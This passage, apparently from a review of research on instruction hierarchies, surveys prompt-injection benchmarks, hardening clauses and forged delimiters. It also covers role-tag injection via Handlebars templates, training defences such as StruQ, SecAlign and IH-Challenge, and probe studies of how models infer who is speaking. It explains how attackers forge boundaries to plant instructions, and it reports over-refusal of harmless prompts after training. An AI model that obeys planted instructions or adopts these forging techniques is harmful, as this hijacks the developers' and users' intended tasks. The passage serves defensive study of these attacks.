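McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer measured hardening separately and across many kinds of rule. *IH-BENCHMARK* contains 2,323 conflict scenarios and 365 non-conflict controls. A program generated the conflicts from 48 kinds of rule, such as a forbidden word, a required language or a ban on a particular tool. For 20 of these kinds, the user contradicts the system message, and for the other 28, a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave.

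The researchers ran every scenario five times on each of the 32 model configurations. They excluded 41 of the 430,080 evaluations because of technical errors. Each configuration's overall score gives the two types of conflict equal weight, and its standard deviation across the five runs was never more than 2.5 points, so chance variation between runs explains little of the large differences described below.

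In some of the tool tests, the model sees the planted text only if it chooses to open a file or product description. It did so in 98.3 per cent of these tests, so very few passes came from models that never saw the attack.

For conflicts between system and user, the lowest level of hardening only states the rule. The second adds clauses that close loopholes and tell the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. On 99 scenarios that appear at every level, average compliance rose from 78.3 per cent at the first level to 93.2 per cent at the second, so the added clauses removed more than two-thirds of the failures. The third level, the strictest setting described earlier, also requires a reply to contain the prescribed refusal, so its average of 85.0 per cent is not comparable with the other two.

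For conflicts between user and tool, the levels are no warning, a brief instruction to treat tool output as untrusted, and a detailed warning about prompt injection. Average compliance was 63.4 per cent with no warning, 69.3 per cent with the brief instruction and 76.2 per cent with the detailed warning, which removed about a third of the failures seen with no warning. The table gives compliance rates in per cent and leaves out the level with the prescribed refusal.

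| Model | User conflict: rule stated | User conflict: rule hardened | Tool conflict: no warning | Tool conflict: brief warning | Tool conflict: detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 32 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 96.4 | 96.1 | 31.0 | 63.7 | 88.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 60.9 | 85.4 | 31.6 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
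| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 33.1 | 70.6 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Grok 4.20 provides the best evidence for hardening. Without a warning in the system prompt, it followed most of the instructions planted in tool results, and adding a warning of a few sentences stopped most of those failures. Nova 2 Lite started from almost the same score but barely improved with the warning, so a developer could not have predicted this difference from the scores without it.

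Nova 2 Lite does respond to hardening in general, as its compliance rose by 24.5 points when the hardened rule concerned the user. Qwen 3's rose by 37.5 points. One explanation is that a hardened rule about the user specifies what to protect, such as a forbidden word, so the model can follow it without identifying who wrote what, whereas a warning about tool output helps only if the model can identify which text came from a tool. The benchmark cannot confirm this, because the two types of conflict use different rules and different hardening clauses.

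The gain in user conflicts may also come partly from clearer instructions. If the system message is "answer in English" and a user asks for French, a model might reasonably interpret the rule as a default that users can change. A clause that rules out exceptions removes that ambiguity. This helps the developer, but some of the failures it prevents may have been misunderstandings rather than cases in which the model gave a lower-ranked source priority.

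### Comparisons of prompt formats

Few published tests appear to examine whether XML, JSON, Markdown or plain text makes a prompt harder to jailbreak, given how much advice exists about prompt formats. *The Format Tax* (2026) tests how requiring a model to reply in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, rather than free-form text, affects the quality of its answers on science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. It does not vary the format of the prompt or measure safety.

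The closest security test varies the format of the untrusted text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes 5,200 runs in which 13 models read web pages containing planted instructions. The models followed the instructions in 3.9 per cent of runs when the page arrived as plain text, 1.1 per cent when it arrived as HTML or a structured snapshot, and 0.2 per cent when it arrived as the server's raw response. The researchers suggest that converting a page to plain text removes the cues that show a sentence is part of a web page.

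They also warn against treating the lower figures as evidence of resistance. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and some models ran out of space and produced no usable answer. The counts are also small. If the runs were divided equally among the four formats, 3.9 per cent is about 51 successes and 1.1 per cent about 14.

These results give a developer at most a weak reason not to convert web pages to plain text. They don't show whether to write the system prompt in XML or Markdown, and they concern prompt injection, not requests for forbidden content.

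### When attackers write delimiters

Anyone who can put text into a prompt can also write delimiters. If the bookshop's prompt ends the reviews with "REVIEWS END", a customer can type the same words halfway through a review and add an instruction after them. A model that relies on the delimiter will treat that instruction as the shop's. Hines and colleagues gave this as their reason for not recommending delimiters.

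McCauley and colleagues measured the effect by delivering the planted tool instructions in four ways, each adding to the one before.

| What the planted text adds | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| The instruction alone | 75.4% |
| Characters that imitate the end of the tool result | 69.6% |
| A short acknowledgement of the genuine content | 69.6% |
| A request to pause the user's task and do this instead | 64.0% |

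The imitated boundary lowered average compliance by 5.8 points, a modest effect given that models failed about a quarter of the tests even when the instruction had no disguise. Individual models also reacted in opposite ways. Nova 2 Lite's compliance fell from 46.2 per cent with the plain instruction to 12.4 per cent with all the additions, while Grok 4.20's rose from 50.6 to 77.2 per cent, perhaps because the additions made the instruction look more suspicious.

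Hardening reduced the disguise's advantage over the plain instruction. Without a warning, average compliance was 14.8 points lower with the full disguise than with the plain instruction. With the detailed warning, it was 7.9 points lower. For Gemma 4 26B with reasoning, the warning raised compliance against the full disguise from 45.7 to 93.5 per cent, close to its 95.9 per cent against the plain instruction. With the same warning, Nova 2 Lite complied in only 17.9 per cent of tests with the full disguise. Hardening therefore gives the marking view a partial answer to forged boundaries, but how well it works depends on the model.

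Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied a common way of building prompts, in which developers use the templating tool Handlebars to insert outside text into a fixed prompt. Handlebars can insert the text unchanged or escape it, which means replacing certain characters with harmless codes. It escapes text by default, but this escaping is meant to protect web pages, and it replaces angle brackets and quotation marks but not square brackets, colons or hash signs.

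Rashidi wrote 16 scenarios, such as summarising a document or answering a support ticket, and built each prompt in seven styles. One style had no role markers, and the others used Markdown headings, typed labels such as "Human:", XML tags or imitations of three models' role tags. The attacker's text forged a new turn in the same style as the prompt. Rashidi tested four models with two goals, running every combination three times with escaping on and three times with it off. Including tests without an attack, there were 5,760 trials. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini abandoned its task and printed the attacker's code word.

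| Style of the prompt and the forged turn | Do the forged markers survive escaping? | Attack success, escaping off | Attack success, escaping on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | Yes | 88% | 88% |
| Typed "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated Llama 2 tags | A third of them | 33% | 0% |
| Imitated ChatML tags | No | 15% | 10% |
| Imitated Llama 3 tags | No | 56% | 12% |
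| XML tags | No | 94% | 75% |

Escaping helped only when it could damage the forged markers, as Rashidi had predicted from the characters alone. Even then, attacks often succeeded, including three-quarters of those on the XML prompt, where escaping had broken every forged tag. Attacks without markers succeeded about nine times in ten. Across all seven styles, escaping lowered the attack success rate from 68 to 54 per cent on GPT-4o mini and from 96 to 94 per cent on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every attack with or without escaping, so the choice of model mattered much more than escaping did.

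With escaping on, attacks succeeded less often on XML prompts than on prompts without markers for GPT-4o mini (75 per cent compared with 90) and GPT-4.1 mini (94 compared with 100), but more often for GPT-3.5 Turbo (100 compared with 94). These tests are too small to show that XML is safer, because each rate comes from only 16 scenarios, each tried three times with settings that make the replies nearly identical.

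The study's design explains some of the high rates. Rashidi sent each finished prompt as a single user message, so the developer's rule and the attacker's text had the same formal rank, and the imitated role tags reached the model as ordinary text. A developer who puts the rule in a real system message may see fewer attacks succeed. But software that converts typed tags into genuine role tags would make a forged turn more dangerous, and Rashidi expects escaping to matter more there. The ChatBug and ChatInject attacks also exploit a model's chat template.

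### Escaping and its limits

Escaping can still defeat many forged delimiters if it targets the right ones. Rashidi advises developers to neutralise the delimiters their prompt uses, regardless of which characters a web page would need escaped. Hines and colleagues suggest marking text with a character from a range that Unicode reserves for private use. Such a character should not occur in ordinary text, so the application can delete any copy that an attacker includes.

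Encoding also protects the boundary. If a customer types "REVIEWS END" into a review, the application converts those words to base64 along with everything else, so they never reach the model as a delimiter. ROT13 is a riskier choice of code. It replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker who knows this can submit an instruction already in ROT13, and the application will turn it back into readable text.

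Exact matching misses delimiters that only resemble the real ones. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that models accept these too, such as a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, and that a filter broad enough to catch them all also removes web addresses and file paths that ordinary tasks need. Escaping also does not stop planted instructions that use no delimiter, which defeated three of Rashidi's four models most of the time.

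There is also no boundary to protect when the user writes the whole attack. If a customer asks the bookshop assistant to play a gossip and give away an ending, marking the message as the user's gives the model no new information. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses structure to detect such jailbreaks. It reduces a request to a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone and treats missing content as a sign of something hidden in the original. Combined with a second check that examines the original directly, this lowered attack success on one jailbreak benchmark from 29.3 to 10.0 per cent. Because the method detects suspicious requests, the result provides little evidence about whether a better-organised prompt makes the model itself harder to override.

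Even a boundary that no attacker can forge shows only where a text came from. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a job candidate's résumé. Candidates may describe their qualifications, which the agent should consider, but they have no authority to tell the agent to hire them. The qualifications and an instruction to hire would sit inside the same delimiters, so the model must still work out that it should treat the qualifications as evidence and ignore the instruction.

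## The view that models must be trained to rank their sources

Delimiters around a document such as a résumé help only if the model has learned in training how to treat the text inside them; otherwise, they are just more text. Many researchers therefore think prompt structure does little by itself, and they want to train models to rank their sources.

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, new markers for five levels of authority but did not train it to use them. When instructions at two levels conflicted, the model followed the higher one in 24.5 per cent of tests. It did so in 66.0 per cent of tests when the same conflicts appeared in plain text without markers.

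About half of the replies to the marked prompts were empty, so part of the problem was that the new markers kept the model from answering. But at most about half of the non-empty replies followed the higher-level instruction. After training, the best version scored 83.8 per cent with markers and 79.3 per cent on plain text, so most of the improvement over the original plain-text score did not depend on the markers.

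*IH-BENCHMARK* provides broader but less direct evidence. McCauley and colleagues gave all 32 model configurations the same scenarios, so differences in prompt wording can't explain why overall compliance ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. Training probably explains much of that range, although the models also differ in size and design.

### Building examples of ranked instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. They proposed fixing this with two kinds of training examples.

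In the first kind of example, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, so the model is trained to follow it. The researchers had a language model write a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They placed these pieces in messages of different rank, and the target reply was the one the model would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

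In the second kind, the instructions conflict, and the target is the reply the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. If a review in the bookshop prompt contains an instruction to answer in capitals, the target is an ordinary summary. To produce these targets, the researchers added a system message telling a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded cases in which GPT-4 judged that the planted instruction had still worked, then trained on the remaining replies without the added message. The trained model should then behave as if a hardening clause were always present.

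Open-ended assistants needed a different method because their users are allowed to give instructions. The researchers had a language model write system messages containing rules, such as a ban on legal advice, and then user messages designed to get around them. They trained the assistant to ignore the trick or keep the rule, and to refuse only if no other reply was possible. For web searches, they trained an attacking model to plant instructions in the results. They treated every instruction in a search result, even a harmless one, as a conflict.

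They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 per cent. Robustness to jailbreaks improved by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model is now several generations old, so these scores are of historical interest.

The jailbreak result is also hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message. Unless the appendix is mistaken, the jailbreaks already had the highest rank, so a better ranking of messages cannot explain why the model resisted them.

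Training also made the model more likely to refuse ordinary questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more training data to solve this.

They also tested whether a prompt could replace the training by writing the whole hierarchy into the comparison model's system message. The trained model did much better, and in some tests, combining the training with the prompt worked best. They tried only one wording, so the result does not show how well the best possible prompt would have done.

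Two studies from 2025 tested how well other models ranked their sources. *IHEval* has nine tasks, all scored by programs, in which the lower-ranked text either agrees with the higher-ranked instruction or contradicts it. Mainstream models struggled to recognise which instruction took priority. According to Bolliger and Jäger, open models scored about half as well when the instructions conflicted as when they were compatible. The tool tasks in *IHEval* provide the tool call and its result in advance, so they do not test an agent that chooses its own actions.

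Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, built tests and training data from system prompts published in OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. Training on this realistic data helped models follow system prompts considerably better. So did classifier-free guidance, which alters how a model generates its reply without changing its weights. Newer reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek also did better, but unevenly, and Mu and colleagues concluded that no current technique was reliable enough.

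### Training the structure itself

Wallace and colleagues relied on the message roles that chat models already had. Other researchers have changed the input format and trained the model to use it.

In *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), the developer supplies the instructions and the data separately. A program then joins them with delimiters made of reserved tokens and removes text in the data that could imitate these delimiters.

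StruQ also changes how the model is trained. Chen and colleagues think ordinary instruction training causes much of the problem, because it rewards a model for following instructions anywhere in its input. They therefore start with a model that has not yet had this training. Some of their training examples are ordinary, while others include an extra instruction in the data and train the model to ignore it. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. An automated search for effective attack text still succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts against Llama.

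StruQ raises the probability of the right reply but never shows the model a wrong one. A model can produce so many replies to a prompt that raising the probability of the right one may barely change the probability of a wrong one. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), from the same lead researcher, therefore trains the model on pairs of replies, widening the gap in probability between a preferred reply and a rejected one. In the bookshop example, the preferred reply would be a normal summary and the rejected one a summary in capitals. In the paper's tests, hand-written attacks never succeeded, and attacks found by automated search mostly succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. The training data contained only two simple kinds of attack, so the model had not just memorised the attacks in the test.

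*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) changes how the model represents each token. A language model first converts every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers process. This method adds a second list of numbers that depends only on the token's source:

$$e_t = E^{\text{token}}[x_t] + E^{\text{source}}[h_t]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token and $h_t$ is a number from 0 to 3 that identifies the kind of source. The word "summarise" has one embedding in a system message and another in a tool result. Like datamarking, the method marks every part of a passage, but an attacker cannot type the mark. The software still has to assign the right source. Bolliger and Jäger's version determines the source from the delimiters, so a forged delimiter that got past the software would also give the attacker's text the wrong embedding.

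| Method | Change to the input | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Reserved delimiters between instructions and data; software filters out imitations | Training on examples whose target replies ignore instructions in the data |
| SecAlign | None beyond separating instructions from data | Training to prefer the reply that ignores a planted instruction over the one that obeys it |
| Instructional segment embedding | A source embedding added to every token | The source embeddings, learned along with the model's other weights |

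Bolliger and Jäger tested what source embeddings contribute by training a version of their model without them. This version followed the higher level in 67.7 per cent of conflicts, compared with 71.9 per cent for the matching version with embeddings. It also refused 57.6 per cent of harmless prompts, up from 2.4 per cent, a much larger difference that a test containing only attacks would not have shown. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that without the embeddings, the model could detect that a passage was marked but not which level it belonged to, and refused as a precaution.

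### Reinforcement learning against a live attacker

A fixed set of training attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist it. In IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues fix only the higher-ranked message and the scoring program, and leave the conflicting message blank. A second model, the attacker, which has no safety training, writes that message. It tests each attempt on the current version of the model being trained and revises it based on the score until it runs out of tries. The model being trained then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning makes the replies that passed more likely. The attacks become harder as training continues because the attacker always works against the latest version of the model.

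The tasks are deliberately easy. If an attacker could turn a small counting task into counting thousands of words, the model might fail because it could not count that far, and training would reward the wrong skill. Some tasks have one rule, such as including the word "kiwi", and others combine up to six. Others ask the model to extract something from a message in a strict format. The rest are harmless requests that look forbidden.

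After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. With a safety policy in the system message, its rate of unsafe replies fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent. Its score rose only from 88 to 91 per cent on a public test of prompt injection and instruction conflicts, but from 44 to 100 per cent on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test. Human attackers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded against the original model on 36.2 per cent of tasks and against the trained model on 11.7 per cent.

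The trained model did as well as before on science and mathematics questions, but its replies became less appealing. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in chat comparisons fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a separate measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Training without the harmless requests that look forbidden raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but lowered helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent.

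Guo and colleagues also tested prompt measures before and after training. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. In the trained model, the measures brought at most small gains in robustness and reduced capability more than in the original, and some made the model both less robust and less capable. This is some of the best evidence for the training view, because it suggests that prompt structure partly makes up for a ranking the model has not learned.

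### Preference training in 2026

Ordinary preference training treats every violation of the hierarchy as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger wanted worse violations to count for more. They number five levels from 0 to 4: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, the user's saved settings, the user's message, and data or tool output. For a conflict in which level $i$ should win against level $j$, the loss that training tries to reduce is

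$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta r - \delta(i,j)\big), \qquad \delta(i,j) = \alpha\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

$\Delta r$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the right reply and away from the wrong one. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The margin $\delta$ is larger when the two levels are further apart and when the level under attack is higher. With the chosen $\alpha = 0.3$, the margin is 4.8 when tool output conflicts with the platform's rules and 0.3 when it conflicts with the user's message.

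Their model followed the higher level in 83.8 per cent of conflicts and refused 5.7 per cent of harmless prompts. With ordinary preference training, the figures were 81.4 and 12.0 per cent. Each method had only one training run, so the 2.4-point gain could be chance. The drop in refusals looks more important. Even the better model followed the higher level in only 71.9 per cent of conflicts between neighbouring levels, compared with 97.5 per cent of conflicts between the platform's rules and tool output.

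*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic program to decide which instructions apply. Software splits a conversation into separate instructions, and a language model identifies the pairs that contradict each other. The program then keeps as many compatible instructions as it can, giving priority to those with higher rank. If the system message requires JSON and the user wants an advertisement in plain text, the program keeps the request for an advertisement and drops the one for plain text. Splitting the request avoids the problem with treating it as one instruction.

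The researchers used these decisions to build 43,380 training examples, then tested the resulting models on *IHEval*. The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The last three columns involve conflicts, and for the middle one of those three, the researchers only prompted the original model to reason step by step.

| Task | Original, no conflict | Original | Step-by-step prompt | Preference training |
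|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a language | 95.8 | 4.5 | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| Following format rules, one turn | 88.4 | 33.5 | 34.9 | 47.6 |
| Using a Slack messaging tool | 94.0 | 1.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Protecting the system prompt | 96.2 | 25.6 | 15.9 | 20.3 |

Training was by far the best method for language identification. But on the Slack task, a prompt alone did slightly better than training, so the original model already had most of the ability it needed. Preference training also made Qwen slightly worse at protecting its system prompt. The results did not transfer reliably to Llama-3.1-8B. Its score on the Slack conflicts stayed at zero after preference training but reached 30 with the step-by-step prompt.

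### Shortcuts that look like role separation

Training and test sets usually put attacks only in lower-ranked text. A model can then score well by learning either to tell sources apart or to recognise attacks and resist them wherever they appear. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed tests to distinguish between the two.

They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data based on Wallace and colleagues' method. Their test prompts set limits on an adviser, such as forbidding a financial assistant to recommend particular investments. They then added an instruction to ignore those limits, placing it either in the user's message or at the end of the system message. A model that ranks its sources should be more likely to obey the instruction when it is in the system message.

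The original model refused every time when the sentence came from the user, but only 74 per cent of the time when it was in the system message. Fine-tuning almost removed this difference, bringing the rates to 99.8 and 99.2 per cent respectively. However, the test used only 50 prompts, and it is not obvious what a model should do when its system message contradicts itself.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples and used attacks only in testing. In each example, the user's text could be read as either data or a request. In one, the system message is an instruction to say whether a text is about a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is a question about what would happen if humans could live forever. The correct reply is "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question.

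The training raised resistance to one set of attacks from 10 to 90 per cent, and to two others from 4 to 33 per cent. But the model had learned which types of task to carry out, whichever message contained them. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed, although it should have switched to the other task if it had been using the roles. In one failure, a user asked it to check the grammar of "Access Granted", and it printed those words, which the system message allowed only in exchange for a password.

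Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the two weaker scores from 33 per cent to 96 and 72 per cent, but the model still relied on another shortcut. Resistance to one type of attack dropped from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent when the researchers inserted general sentences, such as a statement that the model was an AI assistant, before the main task in the system message. Putting the sentences after the task had a much smaller effect.

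To check whether the meaning of the sentences mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced them with blank tokens. In another test, they changed only the position numbers that mark where each token is. Performance fell in both cases as the main task moved away from the start of the text. The model had been treating the first tokens as the privileged instruction and giving the rest of the system message no more weight than the user's message. This could cause trouble because many developers begin system prompts with general remarks.

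More varied training data reduced this shortcut too, but the researchers thought that fixing shortcuts one by one would never end. To give the model a stronger signal of where the system message stops, they instead leave a gap in the position numbers between the system and user text, and train the model with that gap. With a gap of 512, a system message that ends at position 8 is followed by a user message that starts at position 521. The order within each message stays the same. The table shows how well Llama models trained on the original data, without the swapped examples, resisted four sets of attacks.

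| Training method | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking | Gandalf Ignore | Gandalf Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33% | 33% | 86% | 90% |
| Trained delimiters | 35% | 32% | 89% | 93% |
| Position gap | 62% | 37% | 94% | 85% |

Training the delimiters made little difference. The gap greatly improved resistance to TensorTrust extraction, brought smaller gains on two other sets and lowered the score on Gandalf Summarization. It caused no clear loss on ordinary tasks. These results complicate the training view, because the model needed both training and a better signal in its input. They come from small models, and the largest current models may not use the same shortcuts.

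IH-Challenge does not fully answer the objection. Guo and colleagues put attacks only in lower-ranked messages. The harmless requests that look forbidden discourage some shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password appears, but a model could still do better in training by recognising the wording of an attack. After training, GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 84 to 95 per cent on conflicts between system and user messages and from 83 to 95 per cent on those between developer and user messages, but stayed at 86 per cent on those between system and developer messages. This pattern would appear if training had mainly made the model more likely to treat user messages as attacks, although other explanations are possible.

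Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, use training data that rules out the task-type shortcut. In every example, the system and user messages each contain an instruction to transform the other message. For instance, the system instruction might be to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct reply puts the user's request inside the tags without carrying it out. The researchers also swap the instructions between the two messages, so the same instruction is sometimes the one to obey and sometimes just text to process.

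They trained two small models on 9,544 of these artificial examples and tested them on four benchmarks, including *IHEval* and *IH-BENCHMARK*. They divided each model's score with conflicting instructions by its score without them, so scores of 60 and 80 give 75 per cent. The average ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it, with little change on ordinary tasks. The gains extended to tool use and other languages, which were not in the training data. Memorised attack wording is unlikely to explain this, because the training examples contained no realistic attacks.

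The system message still came first in every training example, so the models could still have used order as a cue. When Chen and colleagues added their examples to an existing training set, some models did better on prompts with a conflict than on prompts without one, a sign that they had become too defensive. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

Bolliger and Jäger found another possible shortcut when they trained a model with the platform's rules, the developer's prompt and the user's saved settings merged into one level. The model was not trained to rank these three, but it usually put the platform's rules first. When the developer's prompt conflicted with the user's settings, it chose correctly only 51.1 per cent of the time. Bolliger and Jäger think the model recognised the platform's rules by their wording but had no similar cue to tell the other two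 apart.

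## The view that models judge who is speaking by style rather than by tag

Bolliger and Jäger's model seems to have recognised the platform's rules by their wording. Ye and colleagues think models in general infer who is speaking from writing style, choice of words, position and even plain statements about where a text came from, and that these cues outweigh the role tag when the two conflict. If the bookshop's assistant fetches customer reviews with a tool, a review that sounds like a request from the user could then gain the user's authority, even though the software correctly tagged it as tool output.

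If this view is right, a model may confuse the sources of its text even when the application labels all of it correctly. Earlier experiments had shown that moving an instruction to another message often leaves the reply unchanged, but not whether the model had misjudged the source or had identified it and ignored the source's rank. Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal activity to find out.

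### How a role probe works

When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to find out what information they contain, without changing the model.

In ordinary conversations, tags and style nearly always agree. User text has user tags and tends to consist of questions and requests, while reasoning has reasoning tags and tends to read like analysis. If a probe for message roles is trained on these conversations, with each token labeled by role, it could score well by detecting questions, and its results would not show whether the model had registered the tag.

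Ye and colleagues therefore started with text that belongs to no role, such as a web page advertising a barbecue class. For each model, they wrapped each of 250 passages in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. The five copies of a passage contain the same words, so any consistent difference between their activations must come from the tags. They also added random filler where a model's chat template would otherwise have put some roles later in the prompt than others.

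They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of the tokens inside the passages, leaving out the tags themselves. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the probability of role $r$ is

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,w_s \cdot h_t + b_s}}$$

Training finds a list of weights $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role. The classifier uses them to compute one total per role, and the formula turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. A token might get 90 per cent for user, 6 for tool and 4 for the other three roles combined. A token's reasoning score, which the paper calls "CoTness" after "chain of thought", is its probability for the reasoning role. The user, assistant, tool and system scores are defined the same way.

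Ye and colleagues used a probe only if it passed two checks. It had to identify the tags around neutral passages it had not seen in training and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, even though its training data contained no conversations.

### What the probes found in conversations

The first experiment used a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. With the correct tags, the average reasoning score was 85 per cent for the model's reasoning, 3 per cent for the user's text and 5 per cent for the assistant's replies.

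The researchers then removed every tag. The same reasoning text still scored 83 per cent, although the probe had learned only from the effects of tags and its scores should have become uninformative. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, and the reasoning text scored 85 per cent for reasoning and only 2 per cent for user. The assistant's replies showed a similar pattern, scoring 92 per cent for assistant under the user tags.

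Ye and colleagues conclude that a reasoning tag and a reasoning style activate the same internal signal, and that style activates it more strongly. One conversation is little evidence for this, so they tested more conversations on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They took user messages from 200 real conversations and had each model write its own replies. Then they compared the scores under the correct tags with the scores when the entire conversation was inside tool tags, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains text written like a user's request.

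| Model | User's text in user tags: user score | User's text in tool tags: user score | User's text in tool tags: tool score | Assistant's text in tool tags: assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% |

The user's text kept a user score of 76 to 88 per cent in the second column. If the tags had determined the scores, the user scores there would have been close to zero and the tool scores close to 100 per cent. The pattern was similar across the models' layers, so the tags did not regain their influence in later layers.

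The tags had some effect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, moving the user's text into tool tags raised the text's tool score from 4.1 to 19.5 per cent. The probes could also identify the tags around neutral text, so the models clearly register them. The results show that a strong style outweighs the tag on this measure. This is a weaker claim than the paper's, which is that the boundary "does not exist in latent space" (the model's activations).

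The gardening result may also make the theory look better supported than it is. Ye and colleagues say that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but that a linear probe could distinguish reasoning from the other roles in fewer models. They describe gpt-oss-20b as especially good in this respect. The four-model test covers only user and assistant text, so it does not show that the reasoning result holds for all four models.

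A linear probe also detects only information that a weighted sum can recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which non-linear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones, and warns that a linear probe's failure does not mean the information is absent. A model could keep a separate record of the true tag that these probes do not detect. Researchers could check by training a second probe to recover the tag, whatever the style, from conversations with randomly assigned tags. If the probe succeeded, the model would have the information it needs to rank its sources but would not be using it.

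There is evidence that models track more than style. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) put commands, such as one to work out a simple sum, in user messages, either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. They trained probes on data in which quotation marks went with one of these uses, then tested them on data in which the marks went with the other.

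They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes reached 0.92 on both models tested, while a classifier given only surface features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51. This shows that a model's activations differ between a command to obey and the same command as material to summarise, based on the meaning of the surrounding words. Every command was inside a user message, so the test can't show what effect role tags have.

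### Position and the system message

Models seem to identify system text by its position in the prompt, as they identify the other roles by style. Wang and colleagues had found that their fine-tuned Llama models treated the first tokens of the prompt as the privileged instruction, whatever the tags. Ye and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the activations of gpt-oss-20b, which they had not fine-tuned.

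They took 200 conversations, removed the tags and shuffled the turns. They then inserted a real system message, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token. That message had a system score of about 5 per cent, while untagged conversation at the start of the prompt scored close to 100 per cent. The score fell almost continuously through the text. The probe could not have learned this pattern from its training data, because every role occupied the same positions there.

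This could explain why long system messages tend to lose their priority. Even when the system message comes first, its later sentences have a much lower system score than its opening, so the model may not treat them as system text. A developer who puts a long description of the bookshop before the rule about endings may weaken the rule.

The scores also helped predict the outcome of ordinary instruction conflicts, in which nobody was imitating a source. On 160 prompts with contradictory system and user instructions, the ratio of the system score to the user score predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone. That is a real improvement, but the ratio still often ranks pairs of prompts in the wrong order.

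These results come from one model, and Ye and colleagues note that training on system messages varies widely between models. Position may be an unusually good cue in gpt-oss because its format puts the system message at the start of the conversation. Training that almost always puts system text there does little to teach a model any other way of recognising it.

### From confusion to attack success

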